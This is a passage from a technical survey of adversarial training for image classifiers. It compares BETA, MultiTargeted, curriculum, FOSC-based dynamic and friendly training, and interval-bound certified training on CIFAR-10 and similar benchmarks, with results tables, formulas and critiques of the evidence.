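
$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y} M_j(x+\delta)$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another. It is also a non-zero-sum game, because the attacker's gain no longer equals the defender's loss.

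Their main proposition is that this attacker is exact. If the largest $M_j$ over all wrong classes and permitted changes is positive, the change that reaches it fools the network; otherwise, no permitted change does. This is because an error means that some wrong class has a positive lead $M_j$, so if any permitted change causes an error, the largest $M_j$ is positive too.

The proposition holds for any classifier, including a deep network, but it assumes that the attacker has found the true maximum. Finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether a harmful change exists, which Marro and Lombardi proved NP-complete. The new objective ensures that a perfect search would succeed, but an actual search may still fail.

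The practical version is the Best Targeted Attack, or BETA:

1. For each wrong class, choose a random starting point in the box.
2. From each starting point, take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise that class's $M_j$, and project back into the box after each step.
3. Compare the final values of $M_j$ and return the altered image with the largest.

The defender then computes cross-entropy on the returned image and updates the weights as usual. In the classifier with two inputs, BETA finds the error that the cross-entropy attack missed. The third class starts with a lead of −1, and the best move of length 0.8 raises it by $0.8\sqrt2$, or 1.13, to 0.13.

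Working on one class at a time also simplifies the algebra. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a closed formula for the worst-case hinge loss, which is based on the margin, under changes to the internal representation that feeds a network's linear final layer. It finds no such formula for cross-entropy.

BETA's drawback is that it takes much more computation than PGD. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so ten steps of BETA take 90 gradient computations per image, against ten for PGD. With a thousand classes, they would take 9,990. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey acknowledges that BETA discards all but one of its attacks on each image, even those that came close to the best. The original paper describes a smoother version that trains on all of them, with weights proportional to $e^{\mu M_j}$ for some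 constant $\mu$, so that two equally threatening classes count equally. This version makes better use of the attacks but does not reduce the computation needed to produce them.

### The earlier multi-targeted attack

Attacking wrong classes separately is older than BETA. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced MultiTargeted, an attack that picks a new wrong class at each restart and raises that class's lead over the true class. They used it to test networks, not to train them.

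Their reason was that a gradient search can get stuck. In their simplest example, the input is a single number and there are three classes. Moving left eventually gives one wrong class the highest score, while moving right helps the other wrong class but never enough to change the prediction. An attack that always raises the larger of the wrong classes' leads over the correct class moves left or right depending on its random start. It succeeds from half of the starts, so two starts give it a 75% chance. MultiTargeted runs once against each wrong class, so it always succeeds in this example.

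They repeated this with a million random linear classifiers of the same size. With two starts, the ordinary attack succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that a permitted change could cause to be misclassified, and on 92.39% of those that could be pushed into only one wrong class. They prove that, for linear classifiers, MultiTargeted always finds the worst change once it has targeted every wrong class, if the permitted region is convex. The proof also covers a network that is linear throughout the box.

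Robey and colleagues present their proposition as an extension of this theorem to nonlinear networks, but it lacks the theorem's guarantee that a gradient search will reach the worst change. The 2019 theorem needs linearity for that guarantee. The later proposition does not need linearity because it does not cover how to reach the maximum.

Targeting helped against some networks that others had trained, but not all. MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' secret CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, while ordinary PGD with the same number of gradient computations reduced it to 44.51%. The figures for a TRADES network were 53.07% and 53.70%. Ordinary PGD did better on the MNIST network, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear near its images. The search can therefore get stuck in many places,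 and using all the restarts on one loss works better than dividing them among nine.

BETA as published attacks every wrong class. These experiments also suggest that it could use less compute by targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes, which was enough to beat ordinary PGD at equal compute on three of four CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks.

### BETA as a test of robustness

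Robey and colleagues ran BETA against nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard, with a budget of 8/255. BETA, using 30 steps and no restarts, left robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, a difference of 3 to 17 of the 10,000 test images. BETA was about five times faster on average.

This is good evidence for attacking wrong classes one at a time, but not for BETA in particular. The same table includes APGD-targeted, an attack from AutoAttack that adapts its step size and also aims at chosen classes. With the same 30 steps, it tied with BETA on one network and did better on the other eight by 0.01 to 0.13 points.

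Maximizing the margin alone does not always give the strongest attack, either. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) switched between losses during a single run of PGD. This produced a stronger attack than using any one of the losses throughout, on all 25 networks they tested. If only the location of the maximum mattered, adding cross-entropy to a margin attack should not help. They suggest that switching makes the search explore more of the box.

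### BETA as a training attack

The paper's training experiments use a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. The table lists two saved versions of the network for each method. The "best" checkpoint is the one that did best on held-out images during training, and the other is the last checkpoint. The number after each method is the number of steps in its training attack. The final column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the paper's five test attacks, which is the tightest estimate these results allow.

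| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | PGD-40, best / last | APGD, best / last | Lowest of five attacks, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% | 45.91% / 39.45% | 44.36% / 42.62% | 43.64% / 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% | 47.76% / 42.92% | 43.34% / 41.33% | 43.34% / 40.97% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% | 48.41% / 41.55% | 45.00% / 42.90% | 44.81% / 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37% | 45.22% / 45.00% | 44.32% / 44.12% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
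| BETA, 20 | 82.11% | 49.20% / 48.70% | 45.27% / 45.25% | 45.27% / 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, the gain is small. Under APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, ten-step BETA training scores almost the same as ten-step PGD training but uses nine times as many attack steps. Twenty-step BETA training scores 45.27%, against 44.36% for PGD and 45.00% for MART, but it uses 18 times as many attack steps as either. The paper gives no spread for these figures. In a 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues trained ten larger networks identically with PGD and found a spread of 0.23 points around their average. Twenty-step BETA's 0.27-point lead over MART is about that size.

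BETA's main advantage is at the last checkpoint. Robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. Between the two checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-40 falls by 6.5 points with PGD training and by half a point with twenty-step BETA training.

The last PGD-trained checkpoint has an accuracy of 39.45% under PGD-40 but 42.62% under APGD, which is odd because APGD should be the stronger attack. MART's last checkpoint shows a similar reversal. Because an attack can only overestimate robustness, the lower figure is nearer the truth, and APGD alone would understate how much robustness PGD training had lost. The lowest-of-five column avoids this problem, and the conclusion still holds there. Between the best and last checkpoints, PGD loses 4.2 points, MART 3.7, TRADES 2.4 and twenty-step BETA 0.02.

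In these runs BETA removed robust overfitting, as the paper claims. The paper's explanation, that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting, is much less well supported. Ten-step BETA differs from ten-step PGD in its loss, but also in its number of starting points and total number of steps. A fair test would give PGD nine restarts per image, and the paper has no such run. The surrogate mismatch is also present from the first update, so it does not explain why robust accuracy falls only after training has switched to smaller weight updates.

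### Changing only the attacker's loss

Gowal and colleagues had run a more controlled comparison in 2020. They trained large CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step attacks, changing only the loss that the attack maximizes, and tested each network with a 40-step margin attack and with a much stronger combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

| Loss the training attack climbs | Standard training: 40-step / strong test | TRADES: 40-step / strong test |
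|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.87% / 50.80% | 54.19% / 52.76% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 50.67% / 48.53% | 53.85% / 51.91% |
| Margin | 54.72% / 48.79% | 54.47% / 51.28% |

In standard training, switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to margin lowered robust accuracy by two points. With 500,000 extra images, the switch lowered it by more than three points, from 58.41% to 55.18%. The networks trained on margin attacks had the highest accuracy under the 40-step test, but their accuracy fell by about six points under the strong test, twice as much as that of networks trained on cross-entropy attacks. The researchers interpret this as gradient masking.

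This counts against the view that the attacker's objective is the main problem. The margin attack here tries to increase the largest lead that any wrong class has over the correct one, and by Robey and colleagues' proposition, its exact maximum is as good as BETA's. But it makes only one run per image and can switch between wrong classes during that run, while BETA makes a separate run for each wrong class. Any benefit of BETA over cross-entropy may therefore come from its separate runs. The 2020 study doesn't test the claim about robust overfitting, because it kept only the best checkpoints.

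The best result without extra data comes from giving the two sides different losses, but in the opposite way to BETA, with the attacker maximizing cross-entropy and the defender using TRADES. With the extra images, the original TRADES attack did slightly better than the cross-entropy attack, at 59.45% against 58.98%, so ignoring the labels did not consistently hurt. In standard adversarial training, where the defender needs the attack to find errors, the TRADES attack was clearly worse than cross-entropy.

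A margin loss may help more when the attack takes very few steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that margin attacks led to a somewhat flatter loss around a test image, with a larger effect in single-step than in multi-step training. The comparison relies on plots of the loss around randomly selected images, so it is weaker evidence than measured robust accuracy.

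### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Giving the attacker its own loss creates a complication for the weight update. When the weights change, the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ changes too, so the full gradient of the defender's loss has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}$$

If the attacker maximises $L$ and there is a single worst perturbation, the defender can ignore the second part, by Danskin's theorem. If the attacker maximises something else, the theorem does not apply, but BETA training still holds the perturbation fixed and uses only the first part. The harm may be small with an $L_\infty$ budget, because when every pixel change is at its limit, a slight change to the weights usually leaves the worst perturbation unchanged, and the second part is then zero. Robey's thesis contains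 the same experiments as the paper and leaves the convergence of BETA as an open question.

Newer bilevel optimisation methods try to account for how the attack responds to changes in the model's weights. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) treats the attack as a black box and estimates this response by comparing the perturbations the attack returns for slightly different weights. Its attack is thorough, with 50 steps and ten restarts, but still uses cross-entropy as its loss. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) allows the attacker and defender to have separate objectives. It reports that bilevel methods generally did better than standard adversarial training and TRADES. This comparison is between optimisation methods, so it doesn't show whether changing the attacker's loss alone would help.

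*MLS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can invent better machine-learning methods. For adversarial training, an agent running GPT-5.4 also used the margin in both losses, proposing an attack that maximizes cross-entropy plus a margin term and a defender's loss that gives more weight to images with a small margin. No other agent in the comparison considered the margin explicitly.

A rival explanation is that the problem lies in how the attacker and defender take turns. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a linear classifier in a zero-sum game, where the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. They prove that training may still never converge when each side repeatedly plays its best response to the other's last move, even though the game has a unique equilibrium at which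 the classifier is robust.

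## The view that training attacks should start weak and grow stronger

Mądry and colleagues, and Robey and colleagues with BETA, train on full-strength attacks from the first update. Other researchers argue that a network should face weaker attacks first. The evidence supports only part of this view. Weaker training attacks usually raise accuracy on clean images, and a gradual start may prevent a training run from failing. But the gains in robustness shrink under stronger test attacks, and training attacks that stay weak until the end can reduce robustness.

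### Reasons for starting weak

An attack can grow stronger during training by taking more steps, getting closer to a peak of the loss before it stops, or having a larger budget.

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) increase the number of attack steps during training to avoid overfitting. A network trained on the strongest attack from the start seems to fit the examples this attack produces and does worse on new images.

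In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) control how close the attack gets to a peak in the loss. They suggest that training on very hard examples early may keep the network from learning useful features, or lead it to learn needlessly complex ones.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind TRADES, worry in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that training attacks can be too strong. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network's prediction has flipped, so it can move an altered image deep into the region where images of another class lie. The network then has to give different labels to very similar inputs. Their "friendly" adversarial training stops the attack soon after the prediction flips. They also suggest increasing the budget as training proceeds.

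The collapse of Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks under PGD training supports the worry that strong attacks can ruin training.

### Adding steps

Cai and colleagues divide training into lessons. Lesson 0 uses clean images, lesson 1 uses FGSM, and lesson $k$ uses PGD with $k$ steps of size $\epsilon/k$. The step sizes always add up to $\epsilon$, so more steps make the search finer without extending its total length. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they measure accuracy on held-out images against all the attacks used so far. When this accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, they restore the best weights and start the next lesson. On CIFAR-10 the last lesson uses seven steps.

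This procedure can cause what Cai and colleagues call forgetting. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one network reached almost 100% accuracy against six-step PGD after lesson 7. By lesson 9, its accuracy against the same attack had fallen below 10%. To counter this, they mix examples from all the lessons so far into every batch.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in networks that locate people in photographs (*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*). They repeatedly optimised patches, small patterns that hide people from the detector, and retrained the detector on them. In one experiment, detectors retrained on only the newest patches did worse against the previous round's patches than the previous detector had. Keeping all earlier patches in training removed the problem.

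Cai and colleagues also round every colour value to four bits, or 16 levels, before feeding the image to the network. Their main CIFAR-10 result depends on this rounding. The table gives the share of test images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly under every attack in a long list, including PGD with up to 100 steps.

| Training method | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 45.39% | 46.27% |
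| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Mixed batches, no curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without rounding, the curriculum lowers robust accuracy by four points. Adding mixed batches gives 73.36% accuracy against PGD with up to seven steps, which the network was trained on, but only 2.85% against the full list, which includes stronger attacks.

Cai and colleagues attribute the effect of rounding to the smaller number of inputs it leaves the attacker. But a budget of 8/255 usually still lets each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image land on either of two levels, which allows about $2^{3072}$ combinations. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has to work around it. Rounding helps most for the networks that finer searches break, which suggests that it may work partly by hindering the search. Other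 researchers had already broken rounding when it was the only defence.

### Measuring how far an attack has converged

Wang and colleagues object that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. They trained networks on PGD with 10 to 40 steps of size $\epsilon/6$ and found that the number of steps made little difference to the final robustness. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the whole box.

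They propose measuring convergence directly, with the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It is the largest further increase in the loss that the current gradient predicts for any move within the box. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the attacked image and $d$ for the attack's displacement from the clean image. If $u$ is any other permitted displacement, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \max_{\|u\|_\infty\le\epsilon} (u-d)\cdot g = \max_{\|u\|_\infty\le\epsilon} u\cdot g \;-\; d\cdot g$$

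The best $u$ moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so each value contributes $\epsilon$ times the size of its gradient. This gives

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - d\cdot g$$

Suppose the gradient is $(3, -1)$, the budget is 0.1 and the attack has moved the input by $(0.1, 0.05)$. The first term is $0.1 \times (3+1) = 0.4$ and the inner product is $0.3 - 0.05 = 0.25$, so FOSC is 0.15. The first input value has already moved as far as the budget allows in the right direction. The second has moved by 0.05 when it should have moved by −0.1, and this accounts for the whole 0.15. If the gradient stayed the same, two PGD steps of size 0.1 would bring FOSC to zero.

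FOSC is zero when every input value with a non-zero gradient is at its best edge, or when the whole gradient is zero. Its relation to the highest loss in the box depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is concave across the box, no permitted change can raise it by more than FOSC, because a concave function lies below its tangents. A convex loss lies above its tangents, so some permitted change raises it by at least FOSC, and perhaps by much more.

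Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. They sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. The groups with lower FOSC had higher losses and lower accuracy. As PGD ran, FOSC fell towards zero for each image examined, while the loss levelled off at very different values. Unlike the loss, FOSC therefore measures convergence on the same scale for different images.

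### A threshold that falls during training

Wang and colleagues then compared FOSC at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch PGD training run. It was clearly lower at epoch 10, which by this measure means the attack converged most easily early in training. They interpret this as a sign that the network overfits to strong attacks at that stage. That does not follow from FOSC alone, because FOSC is proportional to the gradient. If the network had smaller gradients early in training, FOSC would be lower even if the attack's search were no better.

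Their more direct test replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. Training on FGSM throughout can destroy robustness, but with only this short phase, the final network was more robust to PGD than one trained on PGD from the start. Late in training, more than 35% of attacks had a FOSC below 0.1, compared with less than 30% for standard training.

Their dynamic training method makes the change gradual. In epoch $t$, the attack on an image may stop once its FOSC falls below

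$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\ 0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max}$ to 0.5 and $T'$ to 100, so the threshold falls by 0.005 per epoch. One training step works as follows:

1. Start each image at a random point in its box.
2. Take one PGD step of size $\epsilon/4$ and compute FOSC.
3. Stop the attack on every image whose FOSC is below $c_t$, and continue on the others for up to ten steps in total.
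4. Update the weights on the resulting images.

The attack with a FOSC of 0.15 would stop at epoch 50, when the threshold is 0.25, but continue at epoch 80, when it is 0.10. From epoch 100 the threshold is zero, so the last 20 epochs are essentially ordinary ten-step PGD training. The checks cost little, because the next PGD step needs the same gradient. (The inequality in the published pseudocode points the wrong way, but the text and the pseudocode's comments agree with the rule given here.)

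### Stopping soon after the label flips

Friendly training looks for a different kind of input. Among the permitted inputs that the network misclassifies with some confidence, it seeks the one with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\min_j L(\theta,x+\delta,j)\ge\rho$$

The constraint requires the loss for some wrong label $j$ to be at least $\rho$ lower than the loss for the true label. In practice, Zhang and colleagues run PGD until the model misclassifies the example, then take $\tau$ more steps and stop. If the model never misclassifies it, PGD runs to its usual limit. They recommend a $\tau$ between 0 and 3. In their tests, robust accuracy stopped rising when $\tau$ went beyond about 2, while clean accuracy kept falling.

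This rule needs no schedule, because an attack needs more steps to fool a more robust network. The average number of attack steps rose during training, with a small jump each time the learning rate dropped. Zhang and colleagues consider the lack of a schedule an advantage over the curriculum and dynamic methods, whose schedules need tuning by hand.

They also prove that the clean loss plus the loss on friendly examples is an upper bound on robust error. Suppose the surrogate loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input. A friendly example with a loss of 1.2 is then enough to bound the error, and it gives a tighter bound than the worst input, with a loss of 5. But the bound holds only if the search finds a misclassified input whenever one exists, and early-stopped PGD cannot guarantee this. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the weight updates either, because the attack deliberately stops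 short of the maximum.

### The gains under different attacks

Wang and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues later added friendly training to the comparison. All the test attacks have a budget of 8/255. The attack in the last row is PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin-based loss.

| Test attack | Mądry and colleagues | Curriculum | Dynamic | Friendly, training budget 8/255 | Friendly, training budget 16/255 |
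|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.30% | 77.43% | 85.03% | 89.34% | 87.00% |
| FGSM | 56.10% | 57.17% | 63.53% | 65.52% | 65.94% |
| PGD-20 | 45.80% | 46.06% | 48.70% | 46.13% | 49.86% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 46.80% | 42.28% | 47.27% | 46.82% | 48.65% |

Dynamic training scores 7.4 points higher than standard training under FGSM, 2.9 higher under PGD-20 and only 0.5 higher under the Carlini–Wagner attack. When each network is judged by its lowest score, dynamic training is about 1.5 points better than standard training, and curriculum training is 3.5 points worse.

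Even the gain of 1.5 points is uncertain, because the figures for standard training are those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that slightly changing the weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, can shift robust accuracy by more than seven points. Wang and colleagues' comparison on their eight-layer network is fairer, because they trained the standard version themselves. On that network, dynamic training raised accuracy from 40.02% to 42.40% under PGD-20 and from 36.33% to 37.26% under Carlini–Wagner.

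Wang and colleagues also cite attacks prepared on a separate network as evidence that weak early attacks help. Under the PGD-20 version, the standard network scored 65.60% and the dynamic one 72.02%. But their clean accuracies were 66.31% and 72.17%, so the attack lowered each score by less than one percentage point, and the dynamic network's lead mostly reflects its higher clean accuracy.

Friendly training with the usual budget adds two points of clean accuracy and leaves robustness almost unchanged. Doubling the training budget to 16/255 improves robustness. The attack can then perturb robust images more, while the stopping rule limits how much it perturbs fragile ones. With standard training, robust accuracy falls sharply at budgets above about 0.06, or 15/255. When friendly training was combined with TRADES, though, the larger budget raised accuracy under PGD-20 only from 56.61% to 57.12%,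 and accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell from 54.47% to 54.36%.

### Tests with AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues compared friendly stopping with growing budgets under otherwise identical settings. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack. In the friendly runs, they increased the number of steps allowed after the label flipped by one at each of the two epochs listed. In the budget runs, the budget grew steadily from zero to 8/255 and then stayed there.

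| Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD throughout | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Friendly, extra steps from epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Friendly, extra steps from epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Friendly, extra steps from epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| Budget grows for 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |
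| Budget grows for 15 epochs | 82.75% | 53.27% | 48.17% |
| Budget grows for 20 epochs | 82.78% | 53.62% | 48.48% |

Friendly stopping raises clean accuracy by three to four points. Robustness appears to fall by less than one point under PGD-10, but it falls by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. These results contradict the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which concludes that curriculum-based methods improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness.

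Increasing the attack budget during training makes almost no difference, probably because the attack still spends at least 90 epochs at full strength, whereas friendly stopping continues to weaken it. Dynamic training also ends at full strength, so the loss from friendly stopping does not necessarily apply to it. But the budget results suggest that a weak start by itself adds little when standard training already works.

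Using strong attacks early in training can even improve robustness. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each image its own budget, and compares runs that do so from the start with runs that first use the same budget for every image. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, starting with a uniform budget raised a wide network's accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 13.71% to 24.36%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80%.

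Weaker attacks also save computation because they take fewer steps, but there are other ways to save it. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) observe that a network's internal values change less and less from one PGD step to the next. Their attack recomputes a layer only where its input has changed enough, and otherwise reuses its earlier result. In adversarial training, it performed about as well as the original attack with 30% of the computation.

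### When standard training fails

The largest recent gains come from adapting CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text, to new classification tasks with few examples, a setting where standard adversarial training collapses. *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) does this using Wang and colleagues' falling threshold. It trains small added matrices and leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged.

On UCF101, a dataset of human actions with 101 classes, the larger of two CLIP versions had a clean accuracy of 1.14% after training with fixed-strength PGD, about the level of random guessing. With the falling threshold, the same model reached 71.85% on clean images and 37.75% under PGD. On Caltech101, a dataset of photographed objects, fixed-strength training did not collapse, but the threshold still raised accuracy under PGD from 61.01% to 72.86%.

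These differences are large, but they were measured only with PGD, and Pang and colleagues' results show how much such a test can miss. Umrajkar also adds a loss term that keeps the network's internal representations of the clean and attacked images close together, so the schedule may not account for all of the differences. The collapsed runs are still consistent with the idea that a gradual start helps most when the network cannot train successfully on the full attack.

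### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Write $\Phi(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss averaged over the training images. If every attack has a FOSC of at most $\delta$, then with a suitable learning rate and enough updates $T$, their theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta^t)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{B\Delta}{T}} \;+\; \frac{2B_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

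The constant $\sigma$ bounds the noise from using small batches, and $\Delta$ is the starting value of $\Phi$ minus its minimum. $B$ bounds how fast the gradient of $\Phi$ changes, and $B_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the input moves. The constant $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards around its peak. Taking four times as many updates halves the first term, but more training does not shrink the second, because it comes from imperfect attacks.

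The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning it curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction throughout the box. The loss then has only one peak, and an attack with a FOSC of at most $\delta$ must lie within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of it. The weight gradient at the attacked image is therefore close to the one at the true worst input.

ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy violate this assumption of strong concavity. As long as no unit switches on or off, the class scores are linear in the input, and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex on each linear piece. With two classes, if the true class's score leads by $z$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. It equals 1.31 at $z=-1$, 0.69 at $z=0$ and 0.31 at $z=1$. The middle value is below the average of the outer two, 0.81, but would be above it if the loss were strongly concave. Every box,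 however small, contains at least part of a linear piece, so a smaller budget does not make the assumption hold.

Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments also suggest that the loss is not strongly concave, since they revealed many separate peaks in each box. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption of strong concavity by citing the related problem of distributionally robust optimisation. In that problem, the attacker's objective includes a penalty that grows with the size of the change, and a large enough penalty can make a smooth loss strongly concave. Adversarial training uses a fixed budget instead, with no such penalty inside the box.

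Even if the assumption held, the theorem would not support starting with weak attacks, because a weaker attack has a larger $\delta$, which makes the bound worse. The theorem describes how much imperfection training can tolerate, so evidence for a gradual schedule has to come from experiments.

### What a low FOSC can hide

Liang and colleagues' example with one ReLU shows how FOSC can fail. The gradient is zero at every negative input, so FOSC is zero there too, even though the attack has made no progress.

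Confident classifiers cause the same problem. The linear classifier with weights $(2,-1)$ gives the input $(0.5, 0.4)$ a score of 0.6, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 can flip its label. With two-class cross-entropy loss on the score, FOSC at the clean input is about 0.27. Multiplying both weights by 100 changes none of the labels, and the same attack still succeeds. But the score at the clean input is now 60, so the gradient almost vanishes and FOSC falls below $10^{-24}$. Dynamic training would stop the attack from this starting point after a single step, even at epoch 99, when the threshold is 0.005.

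FOSC therefore measures whether the gradient allows further local progress, not whether the attack is strong. This distinction matters for its newer use as a warning sign of gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 from different random starting weights. In one setting, seven of ten runs ended with misleadingly high PGD scores. One such network scored 28.72% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.41% and 20.27% for a normal run.

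In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply during training while accuracy under PGD barely changed. Li and colleagues therefore add random noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch. Runs repaired this way averaged 19.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 12.92% for unstable runs and 20.09% for normal ones.

A high FOSC is a useful warning sign here because the loss surface had become jagged and PGD could not settle on a peak. Masking that flattens the gradient would leave FOSC low and give no warning. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) screens networks before running attacks that need more compute, using FOSC and a measure of how well the network's internal features separate. Masking was present in 92% of the configurations this screen flagged, so false alarms were rare, but that figure does not measure how many masked networks passed the screen.

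## The view that the worst case must be bounded, not searched for

Masked gradients, unlucky starting points and early stopping all do the same damage. The attack returns a loss below the true maximum, and the network learns to lower that smaller number. Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that can only err in the other direction. For one image,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{attack}}, y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}(\theta, x, y)$$

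Certified training lowers the right-hand side, called the verified loss, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss in the middle. If the calculation gives a verified loss below 0.69, it certifies that the network labels every permitted version of the image correctly.

The drawback is that a bound can penalise failures that don't exist. On the evidence so far, certified networks compare well with adversarially trained ones on handwritten digits but fall far behind them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

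### Interval bound propagation

The usual way to compute the verified loss is interval bound propagation, or IBP. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), it is at the core of all recent leading methods. IBP gives every value in the network an interval, described by a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$:

1. At the input, the centre is the clean image and every radius is $\epsilon$.
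2. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns these into $W\mu+b$ and $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights.
3. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval separately, which gives a new centre and radius.
4. After the last layer, the intervals give a lower bound on the true class's lead over each wrong class.
5. The verified loss is the cross-entropy for a network in which every one of these leads is at its lower bound.

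This takes about twice the computation of running the network once, with no search. For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. In the earlier example with weights $(2,-1)$ and a score of 0.6, the radius is $3\epsilon$, so the lower bound is $0.6-3\epsilon$, which is the true worst case.

With a hidden layer, the bound can be loose. Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.3)$$

for $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Both ReLUs stay on, so $x$ cancels and $f$ always equals 0.2. IBP puts the first unit between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. For the lowest possible difference it subtracts 0.5 from 0.3, and for the highest it subtracts 0.1 from 0.7. The result is an interval from −0.2 to 0.6, so IBP cannot certify that $f$ is positive. The value −0.2 would require $x$ to be −0.2 in the first unit and 0.2 in the second.

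The pairs of values that the two units can take form a slanted line, and IBP draws a box around it. At each further layer, IBP draws a new box around the last one. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that Mao and colleagues blame this "wrapping effect" for IBP's looseness on trained networks. ReLUs that may switch within the box make the bounds looser still. If a ReLU's input can be anywhere from −1 to 1, IBP records that the output is between 0 and 1, but not that it is 1 only when the input is 1.

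Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On half the range, with a radius of 0.1, IBP puts $f$ between 0 and 0.4. On each quarter, it puts $f$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so four calculations prove that $f$ is positive. This strategy is called branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, keeps splitting the regions it has not yet verified and bounds many of them in parallel. Halving the range of every pixel in a digit image would create $2^{784}$ pieces, so verifiers for images usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off.

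### How training tightens the bound

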